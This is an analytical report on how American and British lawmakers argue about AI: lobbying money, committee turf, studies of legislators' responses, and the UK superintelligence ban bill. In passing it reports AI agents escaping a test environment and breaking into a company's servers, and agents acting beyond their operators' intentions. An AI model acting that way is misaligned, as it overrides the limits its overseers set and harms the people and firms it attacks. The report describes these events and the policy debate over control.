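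Other recipients disagreed with the donors. Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, endorsed state AI rules after the network spent more than $2 million on him. McAdams called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, does talk about "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", but he may have held that view without the support.

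The money may influence what members avoid saying more than what they say. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's spending "obviously affects members of Congress", and gave it as one reason Democrats hesitate to attack AI. This influence is hard to test because a member who keeps quiet to avoid a campaign like the one against Bores leaves no record of that choice. Opponents of regulation also need less help than its supporters, since 41 senators can stop most bills.

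One calculation of this kind became public in a memo generated by software. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries built the software to track Democrats' social media posts. After Jacob Coxon's warning, the memo recommended "hearings/oversight" instead of a bill. It also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon, because Coxon's former employer, Anthropic, gave money to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the memo is not evidence of what he thought.

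Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. The November results make that plausible, at least for members in close races. For members in safe seats, a well-funded primary challenger may still be the bigger threat.

### Trump's pull and the Democrats' "audition"

Republicans who oppose strict rules please the president, who sees the AI industry as essential to global competition and the stock market. Representative Vince Fong of California told NOTUS that the president was the "strongest voice" on why the country needs to lead in AI. In May, Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, whom Trump wanted to remove, came third in his primary. Trump's quarrel with him, which was not about AI, showed other Republicans the risk of crossing the president.

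The effects of Trump and of industry money are hard to separate because both have backed some of the same candidates. Leading the Future spent money to help Julia Letlow succeed Cassidy, and Trump had endorsed her. He had also endorsed the Senate candidates it backed in Montana and Oklahoma. A Republican who repeats the AI race argument may be pleasing the president, the donors or both.

The White House and the industry don't always agree. White House officials disliked the industry's gifts to Democrats, and in March a Trump-aligned group called Innovation Council Action promised to spend $100 million of its own. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no sign that the group had spent anything by June.

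The dispute over chip sales to China makes these motives easier to tell apart. Trump and Nvidia both wanted the sales, and Jim Banks and Brian Mast used the race frame to oppose them. Neither man could expect this to please the president, which suggests that they believed their argument. But both also gained by becoming leaders on a cause with support in both parties.

Local anger over data centers conflicted with Republicans' loyalty to Trump. The president said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data center, while many Republican candidates backed away from unrestricted construction. Far fewer Republicans joined Sanders on superintelligence, so voters seem to have influenced them mainly on data centers, which voters could see from the road.

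Democrats had a different opportunity. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than a hundred of them pressed Speaker Mike Johnson in September to hold votes on AI instead of starting the recess. The request carried little political risk, because Johnson was unlikely to agree and Democrats could use a refusal in the campaign. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt, though it may seem harder when Democrats control both chambers.

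In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026) was unusually open about what Democrats stood to gain. He called the next two years a "two-year audition" on affordability, accountability and AI safety, and said a select committee would help position Democrats as "the party Americans trust". He had not yet endorsed either candidate, so the letter was also an attempt to get commitments from both.

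But Hickenlooper also raises a specific policy in his letter. He warns of war, blackouts and terrorism, and asks colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement so that AI does not advance "beyond our ability to control" it. He can want both to prevent these harms and to help his party win. If Democrats pass nothing, they may lose the advantage. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he told reporters in November, according to WFTV.

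### Why each committee describes AI differently

Congress divides its work by subject, and a chair who can show that AI falls under their committee's subject gains hearings, staff and control over bills. The committee's subject also favors one description of the problem.

| Committee | How its subject leads members to describe AI | What the description brings |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | An industry whose products need national standards | Control over most bills on advanced AI |
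| House and Senate Armed Services | A source of military strength that commanders must be able to trust | A place for AI in the yearly defense bill |
| House committee on competition with China | A contest with Beijing | A reason for the committee to exist |
| House Science | A field of research that needs measurement and testing | Influence over federal research agencies |
| Senate Homeland Security | A source of attacks on the country's systems | Investigations like Josh Hawley's |
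| Proposed select committee on AI | One large problem that other committees see only in part | Its own staff and hearings |

Senator Maria Cantwell proposed an AI framework in October that relied on federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An agency of the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee oversees, would do most of the testing. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House Science Committee, grouped AI with quantum technology and fusion as her priorities for legislation. This is much less urgent than Sanders's framing of AI as an emergency, though Lofgren had mentioned existential risk in 2023.

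Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who expects to chair Senate Homeland Security, has advertised for a policy adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on House Intelligence, says his committee is "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's chips reached China (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Senate Banking had already scheduled a hearing on the subject, because export controls are part of its work.

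The House has to renew the China committee in each new Congress, which gives its members a reason to show that competition with China is urgent. They have also discussed loss of control of AI, but partly by asking whether China might lose control of its systems.

A select committee on AI would have a similar reason to treat AI as a single large danger. Existing committees can handle AI if it is mainly a product, a weapon or an export, but the case for one committee that follows the whole subject is stronger if AI might escape human control. Ruben Gallego, Ted Lieu, Chris Van Hollen and Hickenlooper have all supported some version of such a committee.

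The opponents' interests are easier to see. Ted Cruz, who objected to taking AI away from the Commerce Committee, chairs that committee, and Lau and colleagues cite reporting that incoming House committee leaders lobbied to protect their own jurisdictions. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming chairman of Senate Finance, wanted "to see the specifics". Even Sanders did not immediately endorse a new panel, saying that AI had to be a priority "no matter what particular way we end up approaching it". He may be protecting the committee he expects to lead, or he may think a new panel would delay the ban he wants.

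Contrary to this pattern, the anonymous Democratic ranking member who dismissed Coxon wanted a select committee to take over the work of learning about AI. Giving up a subject appeals to chairs who find it a burden.

Members also choose committees whose work they already care about. Mark Kelly, a former combat pilot, might have worried about who is accountable for an autonomous weapon whatever committee he sat on. Cruz will be a better test in January, when he loses the chairmanship but probably keeps his interest in AI. If he then becomes more open to a select committee, jurisdiction probably explains his earlier reluctance.

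### Defense contractors at home

There is much less evidence about defense companies. Common Dreams lists Joe Lonsdale and Alex Karp of Palantir among the principal backers of Leading the Future. Palantir makes the Pentagon's Maven targeting software and would gain from faster military use of AI. But Leading the Future campaigns mainly against state regulation, and its main target, Bores, once worked for Palantir.

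Members also want jobs for their districts. At the April 2026 roundtable, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms, according to the Associated Press. The Senate's defense bill has extra money for unmanned vessels, which some shipyards will build. A member from a shipbuilding district can support that money because it brings local jobs, without taking a position on autonomous weapons.

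Contractors do not seem to determine lawmakers' positions on autonomous weapons. RTX builds missiles in Tucson and is one of the area's largest employers, yet of Arizona's two senators, Kelly wrote a provision on human responsibility and Gallego has pressed the Pentagon about friendly fire. Their positions may do RTX little harm, because the Senate bill encourages autonomy and most missiles now in production strike targets that a person has selected. Extra testing could favor large contractors, which can afford it more easily than start-ups.

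A proper test of whether defense contracts influence lawmakers would compare the value of contracts in each member's district with the member's votes on limits for autonomous weapons. Members have cast almost no such votes, because the recorded votes were on whole defense bills, which they supported or opposed for many other reasons. Adam Smith, who expects to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony from defense officials. Hearings on contract awards might show who lobbied for what.

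### Members who believe what they say

The simplest explanation for many positions is that members believe in them. Cruz warned about China in 2016, when few voters were thinking about AI and no AI super PAC existed. Don Beyer's degree in machine learning takes far more effort than a press release. Sanders invited Chinese scientists to the Capitol six months before an election, which drew criticism and had no obvious appeal to voters.

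Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, went against his party's line in April when he asked whether the AI race might end in self-destruction. Blake Moore, another Republican, had complained in January that colleagues kept repeating the China argument. Even these two may have gained politically, because many Republican voters distrust AI and may have liked the remarks.

Democratic aides asked NOTUS for a softer label than "critical" even though 80 percent of the public was already concerned, which is hard to explain if members simply follow the polls. West's explanation is money. NOTUS also gives more principled reasons, including fear of falling behind China and a wish to protect consumers without holding the companies back. The aides' requests are consistent with each of these explanations.

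Money and votes can also change what Congress says by changing who its members are. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who designed two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws, won House seats in November with Public First's help. Both did that work before Public First existed.

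## Where do lawmakers get these arguments, and do they work?

Ted Cruz, whose Senate committee handles most bills on advanced AI, told *The View* in September 2026 where he had heard about the danger of AI. He had read all of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread on X. A year earlier, on his own podcast, he had asked Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, for the odds that AI destroys humanity. Musk said 10 to 20 percent, and Cruz recalled thinking "holy crap", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

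Researchers have studied three ways arguments about AI might reach a legislature: witness testimony, emails from advocates, and public discussion on social media.

### What senators hear from witnesses

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages by theme and looked for ideas about AI that both witnesses and senators relied on. She found three that industry witnesses often stated and senators took up.

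One argument was that AI will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". He left out Altman's "one day", much as members drop the qualifications when they repeat warnings about extinction.

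Another argument was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. Blumenthal said he expected no pause in AI development because companies were in a gold rush.

The last idea, "AI nationalism", ties AI to American values. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, cautioned senators against China's state-directed approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's reliance on the market. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China wanted its AI to reinforce Communist Party values. He wanted AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

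Leach writes that senators took up this link between AI and American values after industry representatives had laid it out. The order of the hearings doesn't support this for her main examples. Coons spoke at the first hearing, and Gupta testified at the fifth. Leach places Dally's remark about preserving the American lead at the first hearing, but her witness list puts him at the third. Booker made his genie remark two hearings before Dally testified. Only the two remarks about cancer and climate change came in the order she describes, and Blumenthal could have read the same hopes in a newspaper. Cruz was warning about Chinese AI in 2016.

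Her witness counts also need correcting. She reports 21 witnesses when describing her method, and her appendix lists 21, but she later says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", or 63 percent. The appendix labels eight people as technology industry only, two as both academia and industry, and one as both AI ethics research and industry. Industry's share is therefore between 38 and 52 percent, which is large but too small for "overwhelmingly", the word in her abstract. The industry label also covers people who disagree. One of the two people labeled as both academia and industry is Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a 2023 open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems.

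Leach, a critic of the AI industry, quotes the linguist Emily Bender's view that "AI" is a marketing term, and she holds that AI models copy patterns and do not learn. Anyone who accepts this will regard most talk of AI's benefits as a misunderstanding, which explains her title. But the premise has become hard to defend. By September 2026 AI agents had passed milestones in mathematics and broken into companies' servers, as Reporter.gr's *AI*, a Greek article drawing on The Washington Post, reports. Her complaint that senators let future benefits outweigh present harms, such as scams against older people, doesn't depend on that premise and is still worth taking seriously.

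Leach's method does not establish where senators got their ideas. She did not compare what they said before and after the hearings, and she does not report how often they disagreed with industry witnesses. She also set out to find framings that industry dominated, so she was more likely to notice agreement than resistance. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, yet he later wrote the testing bill with Josh Hawley. And since senators choose the witnesses, agreement between them may reflect whom the senators wanted to hear.

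Lawmakers heard fear of AI as well as enthusiasm at the hearings, and the companies and scientists who promised the most were also among those giving warnings. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the same pause letter as Bengio, told senators that AI able to match human abilities could be worth $14 quadrillion. Altman told them that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

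In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) builds on the ethics researchers' criticism, arguing that the promises about AI, as well as the warnings, distract from its present harms. But the two present concerns she names, data centers and military AI, got more votes and more legislative text in 2026 than superintelligence did.

### A story, a fact sheet or neither

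Leach could only observe what senators said, but an experiment can show what changes a legislator's behavior. Two political scientists at Purdue University, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, ran one for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). They worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank and emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, about as many as there are state legislators in the country.

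The researchers assigned each legislative office at random to receive one of six emails. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described a think tank and linked to its website. The emails also emphasized either technological competition or ethics. All of them invited the office to a webinar on AI in December 2021. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Because the assignment was random, any large difference in response must come from the emails.

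Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, compared with a plain description of the think tank. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain description, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers concluded that stories work as well as expert information, which surprised them in such a technical field.

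The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Offices engaged equally with both, and in an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff (2024) add that this held regardless of party. The race frame was therefore no better than the ethics frame at getting state legislators' attention, at least in 2021.

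A story about China might be more effective in Congress. State legislators can regulate police software but have no say over export controls or the defense budget, so they can do little in response to such a story. The experiment also did not test a story about extinction, and it took place a year before ChatGPT came out.

Some of the 30 percent effect may also be because people would rather read about a subject than about a think tank. The emails with a story or fact sheet gave offices something specific to open, while the plain email offered only an organization's website. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, which suggests that clicks depend partly on whether anyone has time to read email. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI also responded more, perhaps because they had more to learn.

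### Does the public lead Congress?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether members of Congress follow the public's attention to AI. He collected 4.9 million #AI tweets from 2017 to 2019, all tweets about AI by members of Congress in those years, and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used keyword lists to sort them into three frames: innovation (AI as a source of economic growth), ethics (bias, privacy, safety and similar concerns) and competition (the contest with China). A tweet could belong to more than one frame or to none.

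He then compared the weekly totals. The table shows the change in Congress's tweets associated with a fairly large rise in the public's tweets that week (one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly number usually varies).

| Frame | Tweets by Congress, 2017–2019 | Rise in Congress's tweets when the public tweeted more | Could chance easily explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 1,477 | 22.4% | No |
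| Innovation | 417 | 20.2% | No |
| Ethics | 413 | 13.1% | Yes |
| Competition | 187 | 3.7% | Yes |

When Congress tweeted more, the public's tweets rose by only 1 to 3 percent, so the public seems to have led Congress, but only on AI in general and its economic side. The share of Congress's AI tweets that were about competition grew from almost none to about a quarter. Schiff suggests that members may listen only to military and foreign policy experts on that subject. That fits the history of the race frame, which a national security commission did much to spread.

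The finding on competition is uncertain, though. Congress sent 187 such tweets in three years, little more than one a week, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. The keywords also don't distinguish members who want to win the race from those who condemn it, a problem that arose earlier with Greg Casar's use of "racing". The "public" here means people who put #AI in their tweets, many of whom probably work in technology or invest in it, which may be why innovation dominated.

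Some outside event could also have set the public and Congress talking in the same week. Schiff acknowledges that he left out such "focusing events", sudden events that draw attention to a problem. He cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress. *Bottom Up?*, an analysis of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators respond to national debates, local concerns and regional media, so legislators may take cues from several sources at once.

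### From a click to a vote

An aide can open an email in a few seconds, and sending a tweet takes little longer. For either to lead to a law, the member has to form an opinion, give AI time that other subjects also need, back a particular bill, and vote for it if party leaders ever schedule a vote. People can lose interest or change their minds at every step. A legislator might also click on a story about China because it sounds exaggerated.

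Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring effects on votes in an experiment he described to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he met with about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four bills he had picked at random from 16. He could then compare the positions of legislators he had briefed on a bill with those of legislators he had not. The interviewer called the result "an optimistic account of lawmakers", meaning that they respond to information. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with a bill on advanced AI.

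A message that gets attention can also lose support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Warnings about extinction could have the same effect on some members. Coxon's warning got the attention of a senior House Democrat, who dismissed him.

### Briefings and YouTube videos

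The advocates who work hardest to spread the existential-risk frame make their case both privately and publicly. ControlAI, a nonprofit whose US director is Connor Leahy, says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on the risk of extinction from superintelligence and the need for a global ban. Its count combines members and staff, so the number of members may be much smaller.

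The group also pays video creators to reach voters. Its own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its videos with creators have titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The newspaper calls this outreach a change of strategy for a movement whose wealthy donors had spent the previous decade funding nonprofits.

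Schiff's results give the video strategy some support, since public attention to AI came before attention in Congress. They give less reason to expect that members will adopt the frame in the videos, and a senator may answer a viewer's letter by discussing jobs instead.

### Why did members listen in September 2026?

Briefings had been going on for about a year before Congress became alarmed, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in and days of Coxon's resignation. The timing suggests that events and warnings from insiders moved members more than any lobbying message had.

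The experience of Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, supports the same conclusion. In a 2022 talk he predicted that an AI that believed it could kill us would do so. Few people noticed, according to Reporter.gr. He was three years out of college and worked at a little-known nonprofit. In September 2026 he posted that there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Tens of millions of people saw the post, and state and federal lawmakers repeated his concern. His argument had hardly changed in four years. But he now led a team at a company preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, AI agents had recently attacked another company, and the public had become more worried about AI. The comparison can't show how much each of these changes contributed to the attention he received.

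Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, gave Hindustan Times a simpler explanation, that it was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That may be true of most of the 535 members, but many researchers had tried to warn them. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as insiders who had issued warnings before Coxon. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified to senators at the last of the hearings that Leach studied, which the subcommittee titled "Insiders' Perspectives", but no comparable alarm followed. An insider's word was evidently not enough in 2024, when no AI had yet broken out of a test and attacked anyone.

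Ted Lieu's record also suggests that events influence lawmakers. In 2024 he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI and said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. In July 2026 he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the break-in. When Coxon resigned in September, Lieu called the warning "exhibit number 739" for passing the act, according to International Business Times. Lieu already supported the act by then, so the resignation was useful to him mainly for persuading others.

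Other proposals also came before the resignation that supposedly inspired them. The News International credited Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same legislation. But The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* reports that John Thune had told Reuters in July that the bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks". Gold also described the bill as already in the works. Bernie Sanders and Casar had announced their proposed ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon quit. Coxon made these bills more urgent for a few weeks, but talks on the Senate bill then stalled.

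Events and insiders probably explain when members spoke up, while earlier work by advocates and a few members better explains what they asked for. A member who became frightened on September 9 could choose among proposals that other people had already drafted for a ban, an off switch and a testing program. Advocates may also have helped members understand the break-in, since "agents escaped a test environment" could sound like a software bug to someone who has never heard the argument that people could lose control of AI.

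Coxon's thread is hard to classify because it was both a story, about a young man who gave up his shares on principle, and expert testimony. Schiff and Schiff sent stories and expert testimony to different offices and found that each worked about equally well, but they did not test the two together. The thread also reached the public and Congress at the same time, and an election was two months away, so members could have been responding to him, to their constituents or to reporters' questions.

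The warnings had the least effect on people already committed to the race frame. Asked that week whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, President Trump said, "No, I don't have any," and that he was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI". Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Washington had made almost no substantive response, even after more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for a slowdown and the heads of three leading companies had agreed with one. The warnings did change how many members talked about AI and how urgently, and clicks and tweets roughly measure those changes.

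Members who rely on insiders also have to decide how far the insiders' expertise reaches. Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, once dismissed a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would take over software engineering. He now lets AI write his code, and he credited AI safety advocates with remarkable foresight about the technology. But he told The Washington Post that being right about recent trends doesn't mean that more speculative predictions will come true.

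Zelizer's method could show how much advocates add to all this. ControlAI presumably can't meet every member at once, so it could randomize the order of its meetings and compare the bills that members cosponsor soon after a briefing with those cosponsored by members still waiting for one.

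## How do parliaments outside the United States argue about AI?

ControlAI, the nonprofit that briefs members of Congress about extinction risk, also lobbies the British Parliament and has written a bill there. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on September 8, 2026, the day Jacob Coxon announced that he was quitting. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, create criminal offenses to enforce the ban, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

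British and European lawmakers use many of the arguments that members of Congress use, but they don't agree on a rival.

| | US Congress | UK Parliament | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the rival? | China | No settled answer: members name Russia, North Korea, terrorists, American suppliers or the AI itself | Russia in war; foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, in industry |
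| Is extinction mentioned? | By a few members in their own voice, by more as the view of experts | Openly, in both houses; ministers prefer to talk about control | Seldom, though EU law covers loss of control |
| What about autonomous weapons? | No ban; Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgment | No official definition; ministers promise "context-appropriate" human involvement | A call for an international ban, which it can't impose |

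### The Sobel bill

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to the state, whereas Sanders and Casar define it by comparing machines with people. The bill covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition avoids the argument over whether today's models already match people. But officials would have trouble telling whether a system qualifies until somebody had built it, so the bill also lets the government restrict precursors.

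A broad reading might cover more ordinary software. In late November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. Criminals using an ordinary model can evidently make a ministry ineffective for a while.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a member without a government post a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's support, and the government said this one was not the right approach. On September 11, more than 70 members of the Commons and the unelected House of Lords, about one in twenty of all members, asked Burnham to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The next debate was set for November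 13, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would not get much further.

### Extinction at Westminster

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On January 8, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government to recognize publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" (official record, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, from Labour, opened a debate on an international moratorium. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited estimates of a 5 to 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe and called a moratorium with binding rules "frankly, our only hope" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Few members of the U.S. Congress have made similar statements in their own voice.

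Fairfax and Hunt thanked ControlAI for its help, as did Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, who wanted the government to treat extinction risk as a national security priority. The three belong to different political camps, which is some evidence that their arguments have broad appeal, but they did not reach those arguments independently.

No speaker in Hunt's debate dismissed the danger, and they disagreed mostly about what could be done. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, called a moratorium unenforceable and asked instead for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted ministers to consider legal powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, because its testing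 currently depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Hunt used an example from medicine to answer the objection that it is too early to act. In the 1980s, when scientists could keep human embryos alive for only two days, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on them after 14 days. Hunt argued that having settled rules later helped British research. The example is a good argument for writing rules early, but it is weaker evidence that rivals would obey them, because a laboratory that kept an embryo for 15 days would gain no power over other countries.

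Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a precedent and said every country signed it within two years. In fact, about two dozen countries signed it in 1987, and not until 2009 had every country ratified it. The treaty did take effect quickly, but manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, whereas a company trying to build superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

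In the Commons, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent, opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 with what he called "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". He quotes Geoffrey Hinton as putting the existential risk at more than 50 percent (Parallel Parliament, 2025), while Sanders quotes Hinton as putting it at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton has given both figures, so legislators can cite him for very different estimates.

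Most speakers after Mohamed discussed other subjects, such as chatbots that give medical advice, bias against women, and scams. Mark Sewards, a Labour member, described an AI copy of himself that he had built to answer constituents. He had to read thousands of transcripts, and it saved him no time.

### What ministers say

Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered Hunt, talked about keeping AI "secure and controllable" and did not use the word "extinction". Five days later, another minister, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. He said the economy and national security were at stake, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

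Ministers became more alarmed after the summer's incidents. On September 7, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons that agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. But in the same statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he also said Britain must not be a country that "watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere".

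On November 30, Burnham told a committee of Commons committee chairs that the world was at a tipping point because AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's emphasis on beating China.

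Burnham's principle would allow a superintelligence that people could control, so it is not a ban. Sobel thinks nobody knows how to control one, and if he is right, the principle and his bill would forbid the same thing.

It is also unclear how Burnham would enforce the principle. One of his four guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, yet his government had recently rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies. On November 18, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, listed the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British law. Other gaps include the lack of powers to inspect models and of controls on how companies use them internally. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), mainly argues that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. Maria Cantwell makes a similar case in the US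 Senate, but she says safety will help America lead, while the committee says it will help the economy grow.

### A rival inside the data center

In Hunt's debate, Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the closest British equivalent of Ted Cruz's remark about killer robots. He thought superintelligence was probably "winner-takes-all" and worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West building it. He opposed a one-sided moratorium for that reason, although Hunt had asked for an international one.

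Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons program. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, had given reasons to doubt this. The most advanced AI needs massive data centers full of chips that depend on scarce, specialized machines. A terrorist group could hardly build such data centers in secret. It might steal a finished model, but that risk is a reason for AI companies to improve their security, not to build faster.

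Baroness Kidron, who sits with no party, saw dependence on an ally, the United States, as the more immediate danger. She told the Lords that the Ministry of Defence had just awarded Palantir a £240 million contract, and she objected to "outsourcing our national infrastructure to American firms". She feared that Britain would lose the ability to act as a sovereign state long before any dramatic accident.

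Sobel also appealed to sovereignty. He told the Commons "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and called it "a threat actor in its own right" in an article for PoliticsHome.

Buzan and Wæver thought that it is hard to win support for warnings on behalf of all humanity because there is no enemy state to point to. Sobel gets around this by presenting the AI as an enemy that threatens Britain. He still asks for a global ban, but his listeners need only care about their own country to support it. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, uses national interest to argue for cooperation. He writes that no state has an interest in "a technology that no one can control", so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition (Browne, 2026).

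Ministers use a mild race frame, usually without naming an opponent. Lloyd said that British "resilience and strategic advantage" depended on being competitive. Mohamed accepted that the race would be between the United States and China, and wanted Britain to be the country that keeps AI "safe, accountable and under human control".

### "Proceed with Caution"

A special committee of the House of Lords published its report on AI in weapons, *Proceed with Caution*, on December 1, 2023. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee wanted the government to put its slogan for military AI, "ambitious, safe and responsible", into practice and to win democratic endorsement for autonomous weapons.

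Britain, unlike the United States, has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee proposed two. Its definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon was close to the Pentagon's but covered only lethal force. It defined a "partially" autonomous weapon as one that makes only some of the decisions in an attack itself.

The UK government refused to adopt either. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the Ministry of Defence argued that campaigners treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whatever it covers. It said this would be "a threat to UK Defence interests, and at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. It added that adversaries would use legal pressure to restrain Britain while building unsafe weapons themselves.

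The American record weakens the first of these arguments, because the Pentagon has had a definition since 2012 and no treaty has followed. The ministry's better argument was that a ban based on capability could include a weapon that can attack on its own but that commanders never allow to do so.

The ministry did agree that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It promised "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and explained that combat at sea or fast air defense might justify more autonomy than combat in a crowded city. The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as it is in the Pentagon's directive. The ministry also said that publishing yearly figures for military AI spending would be extremely hard, because AI is usually one part of a larger program. Members of Parliament therefore have no definition or spending figures with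 which to check the promise.

When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Viscount Waverley said its title was "for an ideal world" and spoke of a race for AI supremacy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Earl Attlee, a Conservative, was relaxed about the lack of a definition because a fixed one might exclude unforeseen developments, but he warned against moving willingly toward fully autonomous systems.

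In April 2026, a member of the British House of Commons asked whether the military could legally force AI companies to carry out autonomous killing or mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic had refused in its dispute with the Pentagon. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied that his department "does not compel companies outside of contracts", according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). He also ruled out autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human involvement.

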